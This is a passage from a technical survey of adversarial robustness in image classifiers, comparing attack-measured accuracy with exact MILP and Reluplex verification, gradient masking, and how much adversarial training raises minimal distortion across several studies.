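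They compared each defense's accuracy under the type of attack its designers had used with its accuracy under a better one. The perturbation radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Defense | Data | Original type of attack | Better attack | Method of the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
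| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over random choices |
| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD on denoiser and classifier together |

False robustness does not always come from gradient masking. The denoising network had usable gradients, but its designers tested it with adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, so the 75% reflected a badly chosen attack.

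Adversarial training against a one-step attack can cause a network to mask its gradients, and Uesato and colleagues also tested whether training against PGD does so more subtly. The PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. In a sample of 1,000 images, SPSA succeeded on only 2 where PGD had failed. This is evidence against masking, although Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive. SPSA still estimates a local slope, so it also fails in a wide flat region.

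They define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as its true risk minus the risk the attack measures. For accuracy, this is accuracy under the attack minus true robust accuracy. Stronger attacks can only give a lower bound on obscurity, but a verifier can also give an upper bound. In the earlier example of 100 images, obscurity was between 4 and 10 percentage points.

### Two networks with the same flat gradient

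Suppose an image has 784 pixels, all equal to 0.5, and the L∞ radius is ε = 0.2. Two networks have these margins, where mean(x) is the average pixel value:

Network A: m(x) = 1 − 20·ReLU(mean(x) − 0.6)

Network B: m(x) = 1 − 20·ReLU(mean(x) − 0.75)

Both ReLUs are off at the image, so both margins are 1 and both gradients are zero. PGD started at the image never moves.

PGD fails on both networks even with a random start. If each of the 784 pixels takes a uniform random value between 0.3 and 0.7, their average has mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.004. Network A's margin begins to fall only when the average exceeds 0.6, about 24 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of starting there is below 10^−42. Network B's margin is flat throughout the region because the average cannot exceed 0.7.

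The MILP verifier first bounds the input to each ReLU. For network A, mean(x) − 0.6 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the unit is unstable and needs a binary variable. With the unit off, the margin is 1. With it on, its output can reach 0.1, which lowers the margin to 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. The solver returns the image with every pixel at 0.7.

For network B, mean(x) − 0.75 lies between −0.45 and −0.05 throughout the region, so the unit is always off and the verifier replaces its output with zero. The margin is therefore 1 everywhere in the region, which proves robustness without any search.

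The same formulas give the minimal distortions. Only the average matters, so the most efficient change raises every pixel by the same amount d. Once d exceeds 0.1, Network A's margin is 1 − 20(d − 0.1), which reaches zero at d = 0.15. Network B's margin reaches zero at d = 0.30.

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one step or many, at radius 0.2 | Fails | Fails |
| Random sampling at radius 0.2 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
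| SPSA with δ = 0.01 at radius 0.2 | Fails | Fails |
| PGD at radius 0.5 | Fails | Fails |
| Raising every pixel by 0.2 | Margin −1 | Margin 1 |
| MILP at radius 0.2 | Adversarial example | Proof |
| Minimal distortion | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Both networks show the warning signs of gradient masking. At radius 0.5, the region contains every valid image, including an all-white one that both networks misclassify, yet PGD finds no adversarial example. Its success rate stays at zero as the radius grows. These results correctly show that PGD is useless on both networks, but only the verifier shows that B is robust at radius 0.2 and A is not.

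A stronger attack could have shown that A is not robust. An adversarial example made on another network might brighten every pixel, and that example would succeed on A. It fails on B, but this doesn't prove that B is robust. An example that darkened every pixel would fail on A too, even though A has adversarial examples within the radius.

Whether masking makes an attack's result misleading therefore depends on the radius as well as the network. Network B's flat gradient hides nothing at 0.2, where there are no adversarial examples, but at 0.35 there are some and PGD misses them. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, similarly describes masking as a mismatch between the local information an attack follows and the route to an error.

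### Masking and ordinary search failure

A verifier's counterexample proves that an attack missed an adversarial example, but not that gradient masking caused the miss. Attacks also get stuck at local optima on networks with useful gradients. Carlini and colleagues saw this in their Reluplex experiments, where the nearest adversarial example was often 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack found.

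A researcher can usually tell from how an attack failed whether it stopped short or had no useful gradient. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 0.18 when the minimal distortion is 0.15, it had a useful gradient but stopped short. Finding nothing, even when allowed to replace the whole image, means it had no useful gradient. Counting zero gradients, as Mahmood and colleagues did, or changing the loss can then locate the fault. Both causes inflate accuracy under attack, so a researcher can correct the reported figure without knowing which was responsible. The cause does matter for repairing the attack and for adversarial training, which depends on an attack that works.

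Exact verification cannot settle every case of suspected masking, because some defenses are hard to encode. A verifier can in principle handle thermometer encoding by representing each threshold with a binary variable. Random defenses are harder because they have no single margin for an image. A verifier can fix one random draw, but the proof then covers only that draw. PixelDefend's cleaning loop runs a large generative model many times, which takes far more computation than running the small networks that exact verifiers handled in 2018. For such defenses, researchers still had to rely on better attacks.

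## Does adversarial training really push adversarial examples farther away?

If adversarial training makes a network more robust, rather than just making its adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, the minimal distortion should increase. Measuring it before and after training tests this directly.

Bounds from attacks or relaxations may not be enough for this comparison. If the bounds are looser on one network than on the other, they can make a false gain appear or hide a real one. Tjeng and colleagues found that relaxed bounds became looser as networks got deeper, falling further below the true distances.

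Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to make the comparison in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, later retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. To their knowledge, the paper contained the first proof that a defense had increased a network's robustness.

### The 2017 experiment

Reluplex could handle only networks of a few hundred units, so Carlini and colleagues used a small, fully connected MNIST network with 24 units in each hidden layer and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of images correctly. They then trained a second version with the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues.

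They chose ten test images and ran their binary search for each of the nine wrong classes, starting each search from a Carlini-Wagner (CW) adversarial example. This gave 90 cases per network and norm. Searches that timed out gave only upper bounds.

The table gives the average L∞ distances.

| Cases | Original network, CW | Original network, Reluplex | Trained network, CW | Trained network, Reluplex |
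|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 35 cases solved on both networks | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| All cases solved on that network (38 original, 81 trained) | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| All 90 cases, including timeouts | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.219 | 0.203 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it covers the same cases on both networks and every Reluplex distance is a proven minimum. Adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 to 42 grey levels on the 0–255 scale. Carlini and colleagues call this a 423% improvement, but the new average is 423% of the old one, so the increase is about 323%.

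### Could the timeouts have exaggerated the gain?

The 35 cases are not a random sample of the 90, because Reluplex tended to finish when an adversarial example was close. Based on the averages in the table, the 52 unsolved cases on the original network had a mean best-known distance of about 0.078, twice the mean of the solved ones. The 35 cases therefore over-represent images that were easy to attack before adversarial training, and the distances for these images may have had the most room to increase.

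The remaining cases still give a lower bound on the gain. On the trained network, Reluplex solved 81 cases with a mean minimal distortion of 0.193. On the original network, the best-known distances for all 90 cases add up to 90 × 0.061 = 5.49. Even if the other nine cases added nothing to that sum, the mean for these 81 would be at most 5.49 / 81 = 0.068. The true mean cannot be higher, because when Reluplex times out, the best-known distance is an upper bound on the minimal one. Training therefore raised the average distance at least 2.8-fold across 81 of the 90 cases.

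The ratio of the two averages over all 90 cases is 3.3, but timeouts may have inflated both averages, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

### Did the network overfit to its training attack?

Bastani and colleagues worried that a network might learn to resist only the attack used in training. If that had happened here, the attack would have overestimated the gain. CW alone gave average distances of 0.042 and 0.180 on the 35 cases, a ratio of 4.3, so its estimate of the gain was almost correct.

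Carlini and colleagues also compared how much CW overestimated the minimum distance on each network. Reluplex improved on the CW distances by an average of 12.3% on the original network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one. They took the similar margins as a sign that adversarial training had not overfitted to the attack.

This comparison is indirect, because the network was trained against PGD and the margins are for CW. Both attacks follow gradients, but a network could in principle make one worse at finding nearby adversarial examples than the other. The increase in minimal distortion is better evidence, because a proven distance holds against every attack.

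Some of CW's misses were also much larger than the average margins suggest. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, Reluplex found adversarial examples that improved on CW's by 21% to 47%. An attack can therefore estimate the average gain well and still greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example for a single image.

### The cases that got worse

In 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer on the adversarially trained network than on the original, by 12.8% on average. That decrease is small compared with a fourfold gain, but adversarial training did not help every image against every wrong class. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a defense needs testing on a large set of images, and left open how to choose a representative set.

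The averages are also taken over targeted distances, so the factor of 4.2 does not directly measure how much harder an untargeted attack became. That depends on each image's minimal distortion, which is the smallest of its nine targeted distances and can fall even when their average rises. Suppose an image has only two wrong classes, at distances 0.03 and 0.05, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.32. The average targeted distance rises from 0.04 to 0.17, a factor of 4.25, but the minimal distortion falls from 0.03 to 0.02. Nothing suggests that this happened often in the experiment.

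### Does the gain carry over to other norms?

Adversarial training with PGD usually protects against L∞ changes. The L1 results are too incomplete to show whether it also made the network more robust under that norm. Reluplex solved 64 of the 90 L1 cases on the adversarially trained network but only 6 on the original. Over all 90 cases, the average L1 distance was 7.49 for the original network and 8.13 for the trained one, an increase of 8%. Most of the original network's distances are upper bounds, so the true increase could be larger. The increase was also only 8% when measured with the CW attack alone.

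An earlier experiment on a different kind of model shows that hardening a classifier under one norm can weaken it under others. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) studied boosted trees trained to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree compares individual pixels with thresholds, so a MILP can represent the model exactly with a binary variable for each comparison.

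Each round of training added adversarial examples to harden the model. Each example changed at most 28 of the 784 pixels, by any amount, which is a limit in the L0 norm (the number of changed pixels). After 1,000 rounds, the model had trained on more than 11 million of them, and its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original model.

The hardened model had the largest L0 distances of any model Kantchelian and colleagues tested, but its L1, L2 and L∞ distances were significantly smaller than those of the original trees. The solver finished on the original trees but was still running after a day on the hardened model, so the researchers reported the best adversarial examples it found within an hour. The distances to these examples are upper bounds on the true minimum distances. Closer examples may exist, so the L0 gain is unproven, but the losses under the other three norms are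 certain because the true distances can't be larger than those reported.

The result shows that a proven gain in L∞ is no reason to assume a gain in another norm. It does not establish that PGD training weakens a network under L1, because the models were boosted trees and the training used an L0 attack, which is very different from PGD.

### Measurements on larger networks

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, repeated the before-and-after comparison on larger networks and more images. They took 100 test images per dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each one, they searched a grid of L∞ radii in steps of 0.002 on MNIST and 1/255 on the other datasets, with up to an hour per query. Their distances are untargeted, so they measure an image's minimal distortion directly.

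Each search gives the largest radius at which the verifier proved robustness and the smallest at which it found an adversarial example. The minimal distortion lies between them. Bosman and colleagues report the average of the first radius and the average gap between the two, which give a range for the mean minimal distortion. Dividing the ends of the ranges gives the smallest and largest gain consistent with the results. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

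| Network | Standard training | PGD training | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 512 units | 0.031–0.033 | 0.268–0.271 | 8 to 9 times |
| MNIST, fully connected, about 3,000 units | 0.073–0.076 | 0.290–0.293 | About 4 times |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.138–0.150 | 0.159–0.196 | 1.1 to 1.4 times |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, trained at radius 0.1 | 0.127–0.143 | 0.133–0.186 | 0.9 to 1.5 times |
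| MNIST, medium convolutional, trained at radius 0.3 | 0.127–0.143 | 0.288–0.324 | 2.0 to 2.6 times |
| GTSRB, fully connected, about 1,000 units | 0.008–0.013 | 0.027–0.032 | 2 to 4 times |
| GTSRB, fully connected, about 6,000 units | 0.007–0.017 | 0.015–0.044 | 0.9 to 6 times |

The results for the two fully connected MNIST networks confirm the 2017 result on networks with many more units than before. The gaps are barely wider than the grid spacing, so timeouts hardly affect the averages. However, the eightfold gain is measured against an unusually weak network, the standard 512-unit one, which classified only 75.7% of test images correctly. Elsewhere in the paper, Bosman and colleagues give slightly lower test averages for the standard networks, 0.027 and 0.068, which would make both gains a little larger.

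Leaving out misclassified images overstates the benefit of a defense that lowers accuracy. PGD training cut the 3,000-unit network's accuracy from 94.1% to 78.2%, so its average distance covers only 77 of the 100 images. If a misclassified image counts as having distance zero, the gain falls from about 4 to 3.3.

The average is also a poor guide to the weakest images. On the 3,000-unit network, the smallest proven radius for any test image was 0.005 with standard training and 0.007 with PGD training, a difference of one grid step. So although PGD training quadrupled the average distance, some images remained almost as easy to attack as the weakest ones were with standard training.

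Training against a one-step attack also increased robustness. Bosman and colleagues trained the same two MNIST networks with the fast gradient method, starting each step from a random point. The average proven radius was 0.174 on the smaller network and 0.223 on the larger one, about 5.6 and 3 times the radii under standard training. Carlini and colleagues had written that training with such a weak attack does not substantially increase robustness to stronger ones. That claim is too pessimistic for these two networks, though the random starts may have helped.

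The convolutional networks are harder to judge. The gain at training radius 0.3 is clear, but at radius 0.1 the ranges overlap, so the network may not have improved. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their comparison because verification was so incomplete. For the PGD-trained version of one of them, no query succeeded on 62% of the images.

### Why the gain depends on the training radius

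After adversarial training, the average distance was often close to the radius used in training. The fully connected MNIST networks averaged 0.174 and 0.223 after training at 0.2, and 0.268 and 0.290 after training at 0.3. The smaller GTSRB network averaged 0.027 after training at 8/255 (about 0.031).

A likely explanation is that PGD searches only the allowed region, so training directly penalizes only the adversarial examples inside it. This would also explain the doubtful result for the medium convolutional network. With standard training, its nearest adversarial examples were already at least 0.127 away on average, so many of them lay beyond the training radius of 0.1.

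The factor of 4.2 therefore depends on how close the adversarial examples were to begin with, how large a radius the trainer chose, and whether the network could learn to resist changes of that size, so it is not a general property of adversarial training. Mądry's standard radius for MNIST is 0.3. If Carlini and colleagues also used it, their trained network fell well short of that radius, since its average targeted distance was at most about 0.203. With only 24 units per layer, the network may have been too small to do better.

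### Ten images and one pair of networks

The 35 solved cases in the 2017 experiment come from at most ten images, so they are not 35 independent measurements. Bosman and colleagues later found a mean distance of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 across images on one standard MNIST network. With that spread, the standard error for the mean of ten random images would be roughly 0.012, or about 17% of the mean. An error of that size makes the exact gain uncertain, but it could hardly produce a fourfold gain by chance.

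The choice of digits could matter too. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of distances on MNIST classifiers usually differs significantly between classes, and a sample of ten images that covers every digit has only one image of each.

The images with the closest adversarial examples also differ from one network to another. Among twelve MNIST networks with standard training, the average rank correlation between two networks' distances on the same test images was only 0.39. Some of the seven cases that got worse may therefore reflect ordinary differences between networks rather than harm from adversarial training.

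Networks that differ only in their random seed can give very different verification results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks without adversarial examples, each with a different seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. At L∞ radius 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks.

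This variation looks much smaller when expressed as a distance. The average proven share fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points is therefore equivalent to a shift of roughly 0.001 in radius, about 14% of 0.007. If the small 2017 network varied by a similar proportion, the seed could easily explain a gain of 10% or 20%, like the smallest ones in the table above, but not a factor of 4.2. Le and Cao did not test adversarially trained networks, which may vary more or less.

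In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained a convolutional MNIST network on adversarial examples of the digits 1, 3 and 6, and checked just one image of each digit before and after retraining. The number of wrong classes that Reluplex could reach fell from five to two for the 1, and from two to none for the 3 and the 6.

The check covered only the fully connected part of the network. Xu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.6 in the features entering that part, not in the pixels. Retraining can change the scale of those features. If every feature doubles and the next layer's weights halve, the network's output stays the same, but a change of 0.6 has half its former effect. The result is consistent with a real gain but does not show that adversarial images moved farther away.

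### Are adversarially trained networks easier to verify?

Carlini and colleagues found that Reluplex solved 81 L∞ cases on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the other. This surprised them, because the searches on the adversarially trained network started from larger distances. They suspected that this network made less use of its ReLUs' on-off switching. To test this, they counted the ReLUs that changed state between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks.

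That test does not rule out their explanation. The adversarial examples were about four times farther away on the adversarially trained network, yet a similar number of units changed state between the input and the adversarial example. Over an equal distance, fewer units may have changed state on that network, leaving fewer unstable units to slow the verifier.

Bosman and colleagues found the opposite on larger networks, where more queries timed out after adversarial training. On the 512-unit MNIST network, 3 queries timed out after standard training and 178 after PGD training. On the 3,000-unit network, the number rose from 40 to 227. They attribute the difficulty to queries near the boundary between robust and vulnerable radii, but the 2017 searches also approached that boundary. The two studies used different verifiers, network sizes and types of query, so the cause of the disagreement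 remains unclear.

The type of robust training also matters. Bosman and colleagues tested a third version of the small convolutional network, trained with a certified defense called DiffAI. Verification timed out 156 times on this version, compared with 484 times on the standard version and 1,884 on the PGD-trained one. Its average proven radius was slightly smaller than the PGD-trained version's (0.149 versus 0.159), but the average gap between that radius and the nearest adversarial example found was only 0.006, compared with 0.037.

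## Where did verified accuracy fall below the reported accuracy?

Papers usually report a defense's accuracy at one radius rather than an average distance. Checking that accuracy requires a verifier to examine every test image at that radius. Tjeng and colleagues did this for eleven combinations of network and radius, and Xiao and colleagues then used the same MILP verifier on networks trained with PGD. In most cases the accuracy under PGD was too high, by more than ten percentage points for one network.

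### Networks trained with PGD

To put the two studies in the same units, the table converts the error rates that Tjeng and colleagues report to accuracies by subtracting them from 100%. The last column gives the overstatement, which is attack accuracy minus true robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues call this difference obscurity. The overstatement is a range in most rows because of timeouts.

The first two rows come from Tjeng and colleagues. Adv-MLP_B is a fully connected network with two layers of 200 units, and Adv-CNN_A is a small convolutional network. The other rows come from Xiao and colleagues, who used the same convolutional design. Their "control" networks combine PGD training with changes that speed up verification, and their "stability" networks add a penalty on unstable ReLUs.

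| Network | Data and radius | Attack accuracy (PGD) | Verifier upper bound | Verified accuracy | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-MLP_B | MNIST, 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% | 0.7 |
| Adv-CNN_A | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| Control | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12% | 94.45% | 91.58% | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Stability | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% | 0.8 |
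| Control | MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 90.71% | 86.45% | 2.4 to 6.7 |
| Stability | MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.98% | 89.79% | 3.2 to 3.4 |
| Control | MNIST, 0.3 | 91.64% | 83.83% | 77.99% | 7.8 to 13.7 |
| Stability | MNIST, 0.3 | 92.05% | 81.70% | 80.68% | 10.4 to 11.4 |
| Control | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.58% | 50.23% | 45.53% | 1.4 to 6.1 |
| Stability | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.92% | 47.79% | 45.93% | 2.1 to 4.0 |
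| Control | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.28% | 33.46% | 7.09% | 0 to 24.2 |
| Stability | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.78% | 22.74% | 20.27% | 4.0 to 6.5 |

Adv-MLP_B was the only network for which the verifier settled every image. The network misclassified 402 of the 10,000 test images without any attack. Of the rest, PGD found adversarial examples for 501, while the verifier found them for 572 and proved the other 9,026 robust. PGD missed 71 of the 572 vulnerable images, about one in eight. The whole check took roughly ten hours on eight processor cores.

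The exact result also shows how much a relaxation can underestimate robust accuracy. For Adv-MLP_B, an incomplete verifier had provided the best earlier lower bound, 84.59%, and the attack gave an upper bound of 90.97%. The true value was 90.26%, so the relaxation accounted for almost nine tenths of the gap between the bounds and the attack for the rest. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the same pattern for PGD-trained networks in general.

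For Adv-CNN_A, the verifier found adversarial examples for 11 more images than PGD did, so the reported accuracy of 95.90% was too high. The verifier reached its 20-minute limit on another 300 images. Depending on how many of those have adversarial examples, the true accuracy is between about 0.1 and 3 percentage points lower than reported.

### The overstatement at radius 0.3

PGD missed a much larger share of the vulnerable images at the larger MNIST radii. At radius 0.3, the stability network misclassified 267 unaltered images. Among the rest, PGD fooled it on 528, but the verifier found adversarial examples for 1,563, so PGD missed at least 66% of the vulnerable images. At radius 0.1, the network had at least 430 vulnerable images, and PGD missed at least 75 of them, or about 17%.

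PGD made robustness at 0.3 look almost as easy to achieve as robustness at 0.1. Accuracy under PGD fell by only 3.1 points between the two stability networks, from 95.13% to 92.05%. True robust accuracy fell by at least 12.6 points, from at least 94.33% to at most 81.70%.

The control network at 0.3 has a wider range because the verifier timed out on 584 images, compared with 102 for the stability network. Its reported accuracy could therefore be overstated by more or less than the stability network's, and the verification results don't show which network is more robust. The stability network is 0.4 points ahead under PGD, but the control network's true accuracy could be anywhere from 2.7 points below the stability network's lower bound to 2.1 points above its upper bound.

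Xiao and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack, which they describe as strong. The overstatements measure that attack's error, and a stronger attack might have found some of the adversarial examples it missed.

### Networks with certified training

Tjeng and colleagues found the same growth with radius in networks that were never trained on PGD examples. These networks, called LP_d-CNN_A, also have the small convolutional design, but they were trained with a certified method based on linear programming. The verifier reached a definite answer for every image on all four MNIST versions, each tested at the radius it was trained for.

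| Radius | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Overstatement, in points | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.1 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.8 | 43% |

At radius 0.4, the error rate under PGD was 39.22%, while the true rate was 48.98%. The overstatement of accuracy grew partly because more images were vulnerable, so there were more for PGD to miss. But the share of vulnerable images it missed also rose, from about a tenth to more than two fifths. Overfitting to PGD cannot explain this, because PGD was not used in training.

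At 0.3, the stability network, which was trained adversarially, can be compared with LP_d-CNN_A, which has the same design but used certified training. The stability network led by 14.8 points under PGD (92.05% against 77.30%), but by only 6.5 to 7.5 points in verified accuracy. It was more robust, but by about half as much as the attacks suggested. The two studies may have run PGD with different settings, which would affect the PGD gap but not the verified one.

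A large radius relative to the pixel scale may widen the gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy more than difficult images do. On CIFAR-10, where the radii are far smaller, PGD overstated the accuracy of a certified network by 1.6 to 2.0 points at a radius of 2/255, and the accuracy of a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs by 0.8 to 1.1 points at 8/255. The residual network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, so there were few vulnerable images for PGD to miss.

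### Refuted claims and undecided ones

Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so a verifier can refute only the claim that true robust accuracy is that high. To do so, it has to find enough adversarial examples to bring its own upper bound below the PGD accuracy.

A low verified accuracy does not by itself show that the reported accuracy is wrong, because the verifier may only have timed out. The clearest case is the MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained with PGD alone. It scored 95.04% under PGD, but the verifier proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust. The verifier's upper bound for those 100 images was 96%, which means that only 4 were misclassified or had counterexamples. The verifier timed out on the other 77, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the reported 95.04%.

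Verifying the same network with a different solver can give a different verdict. Tjeng and colleagues checked LP_d-CNN_A at radius 0.1 with the commercial solver Gurobi and two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK.

| Solver | Verifier upper bound | Verified accuracy | Does it refute PGD's 95.89%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 95.62% | 95.62% | Yes |
| Cbc | 95.70% | 95.18% | Yes |
| GLPK | 96.50% | 92.70% | No |

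GLPK ran out of time on 3.8% of the images. It was the only one of the three solvers that did not refute the accuracy measured with the attack, even though its verified accuracy was the lowest.

Another certified network, SDP_d-MLP_A, shows that an image can be robust even when the verifier times out on it. The network scored 88.49% under PGD at radius 0.1. The MILP verifier proved 69.19% of the images robust, found enough adversarial examples to cap true accuracy at 85.64%, and timed out on the remaining 1,645. An older incomplete verifier, based on the same relaxation as the network's training, had already proved 372 of those robust, or nearly a quarter. Combining the proofs raises verified accuracy to 72.91%, but the claimed 88.49% is still at least 2.8 points too high.

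The verifier can also time out on images that have adversarial examples. For the control network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD gave an upper bound of 31.28%, lower than the verifier's 33.46%, so PGD must have fooled the network on at least 218 images where the verifier ran out of time. True robust accuracy is between 7.09% and 31.28%, and the verifier's results are no evidence that PGD's figure was too high. The gap is smaller for the MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained with PGD and a penalty on large weights, which had 95.25% accuracy under PGD and a verifier upper bound of 95.98%.

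This wide range can make comparing defenses by verified accuracy misleading. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability penalty raised verified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%, but Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to faster verification. The control network may even be the more robust of the two, because its true adversarial accuracy could be as high as 31.28%, while the stability network's is at most 22.74%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

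A strict refutation also requires measuring the reported and verified accuracies on the same images. Xiao and colleagues trained larger networks with the stability penalty but verified them only on the first 1,000 test images. Their PGD accuracies must come from a larger set, since an accuracy such as 93.25% would mean 932.5 correct images out of 1,000.

| Larger stability network | Attack accuracy (PGD) | Verifier upper bound, first 1,000 images | Verified accuracy, first 1,000 images |
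|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.58% | 95.60% | 95.60% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 94.19% | 90.40% | 89.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.25% | 83.70% | 59.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.61% | 51.00% | 41.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.69% | 25.20% | 19.80% |

For a random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of the upper bound at MNIST radius 0.3 would be about 1.2 points. The gap of 9.6 points is eight times as large, so the attack accuracy was almost certainly too high. At radius 0.1, the gap is 1.0 point and the standard error is about 0.6, so the difference could be due to the choice of images. In the CIFAR-10 row at 2/255, the 0.4-point difference is well within sampling error, so it is not evidence that PGD outperformed the verifier.

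### Later checks

Later studies used stronger attacks and faster verifiers, but for most adversarially trained networks they could neither confirm nor refute the reported accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked such networks with 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. Their best MNIST networks kept 98.66% accuracy at radius 0.1 and 96.27% at 0.3. A MILP solver with ten minutes per image could not prove a useful lower bound on accuracy at either radius.

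They also describe a handwritten 8 for which the same long PGD attack failed to change a small convolutional network's answer at radius 0.1. An exhaustive search then found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify the image as a 2. The attack had used ten restarts and 200 steps, and PGD usually misses few vulnerable images at this radius.

The "verified error" in such papers can include images for which no attack was found. If neither the MILP solver nor a relaxation settled an image in time, Gowal and colleagues counted it as attackable, so their figure combines counterexamples with timeouts. One of their networks, trained with interval arithmetic, had 93.88% accuracy under PGD at radius 0.3 and 91.95% verified accuracy. PGD therefore overstated the network's robustness by at most 1.93 points, and possibly by less, since some of the difference may come from timeouts.

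Faster verifiers have since turned one undecided case into a confirmation. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, which turns combinations of ReLU states that the search has already ruled out into extra constraints for the rest of the search. Ladner and colleagues list it among the components of α,β-CROWN in 2026. The 2025 paper compares several verifiers on networks with PGD-style adversarial training. For an MNIST network called CNN-A-Adv, the upper bound on true robust accuracy was 76.5%, and the verified accuracy depended heavily on the program:

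| Verifier | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Venus2 | 35.5% |
| ERAN | 44.5% |
| β-CROWN | 71.0% |
| BICCOS, default version | 75.5% |
| BICCOS, two simpler versions | 76.5% |

Every row of the table is for the same network. The verified accuracy in the last row equals the upper bound, so the bound was exact for the images tested, even though Venus2 left a gap of 41 points. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 images, so the two figures might differ slightly on a full test set. On a larger network, CNN-B-Adv, BICCOS raised verified accuracy from β-CROWN's 47.5% to 54.5%, but the upper bound was 65.0%, which left 10.5% of the images undecided.

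*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports a much higher figure for CIFAR-10: 94% certified for PGD-trained networks at small perturbations, using methods from α,β-CROWN. That is probably not a share of all test images, because verified accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, and the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues built for radius 2/255 classified only 84.46% of unaltered images correctly. The 94% may cover only correctly classified images. If so, it shows that proofs are often possible at small radii but is little evidence of the accuracy a defense would report. The system runs fast attacks before it attempts a proof, which made verification five times faster. This order also prevents the problem in the CIFAR-10 control network, where the verifier spent its time on images that PGD could already break.

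Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that there can still be a large gap between attack accuracy and verified accuracy, made up of inputs that the attack didn't break and the verifier couldn't decide. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks with PGD and used them as teachers. Each student network had the same design and learned to match its teacher's outputs, while a second term in its loss made it easier to certify. They measured attack accuracy with AutoAttack and verified accuracy with α,β-CROWN.

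| Data and radius | Teacher, attack accuracy | Student, attack accuracy | Student, verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues list the teachers' verified accuracy as approximately zero, because α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few for that conclusion. Even if the verifier could prove a quarter of all images robust within the limit, it would fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time. Since AutoAttack rarely succeeded against the MNIST teachers, most of the ten failures were probably timeouts.

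On MNIST at radius 0.3, AutoAttack overstated the student's robustness by at most 0.7 percentage points, while 40-step PGD overstated that of the 2018 stability network by at least 10.4. The two networks were also trained differently, so the smaller error may not be due to AutoAttack alone.

At radius 0.3 on MNIST, the student's verified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's attack accuracy (93.83%). The student is therefore more robust on this test set by at least 15 images in 10,000, even though the teacher's true robust accuracy is unknown. In the other four rows, the teacher's attack accuracy is higher than the student's verified accuracy, so either network could be more robust.

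## Why do attacks miss adversarial examples that a verifier finds?

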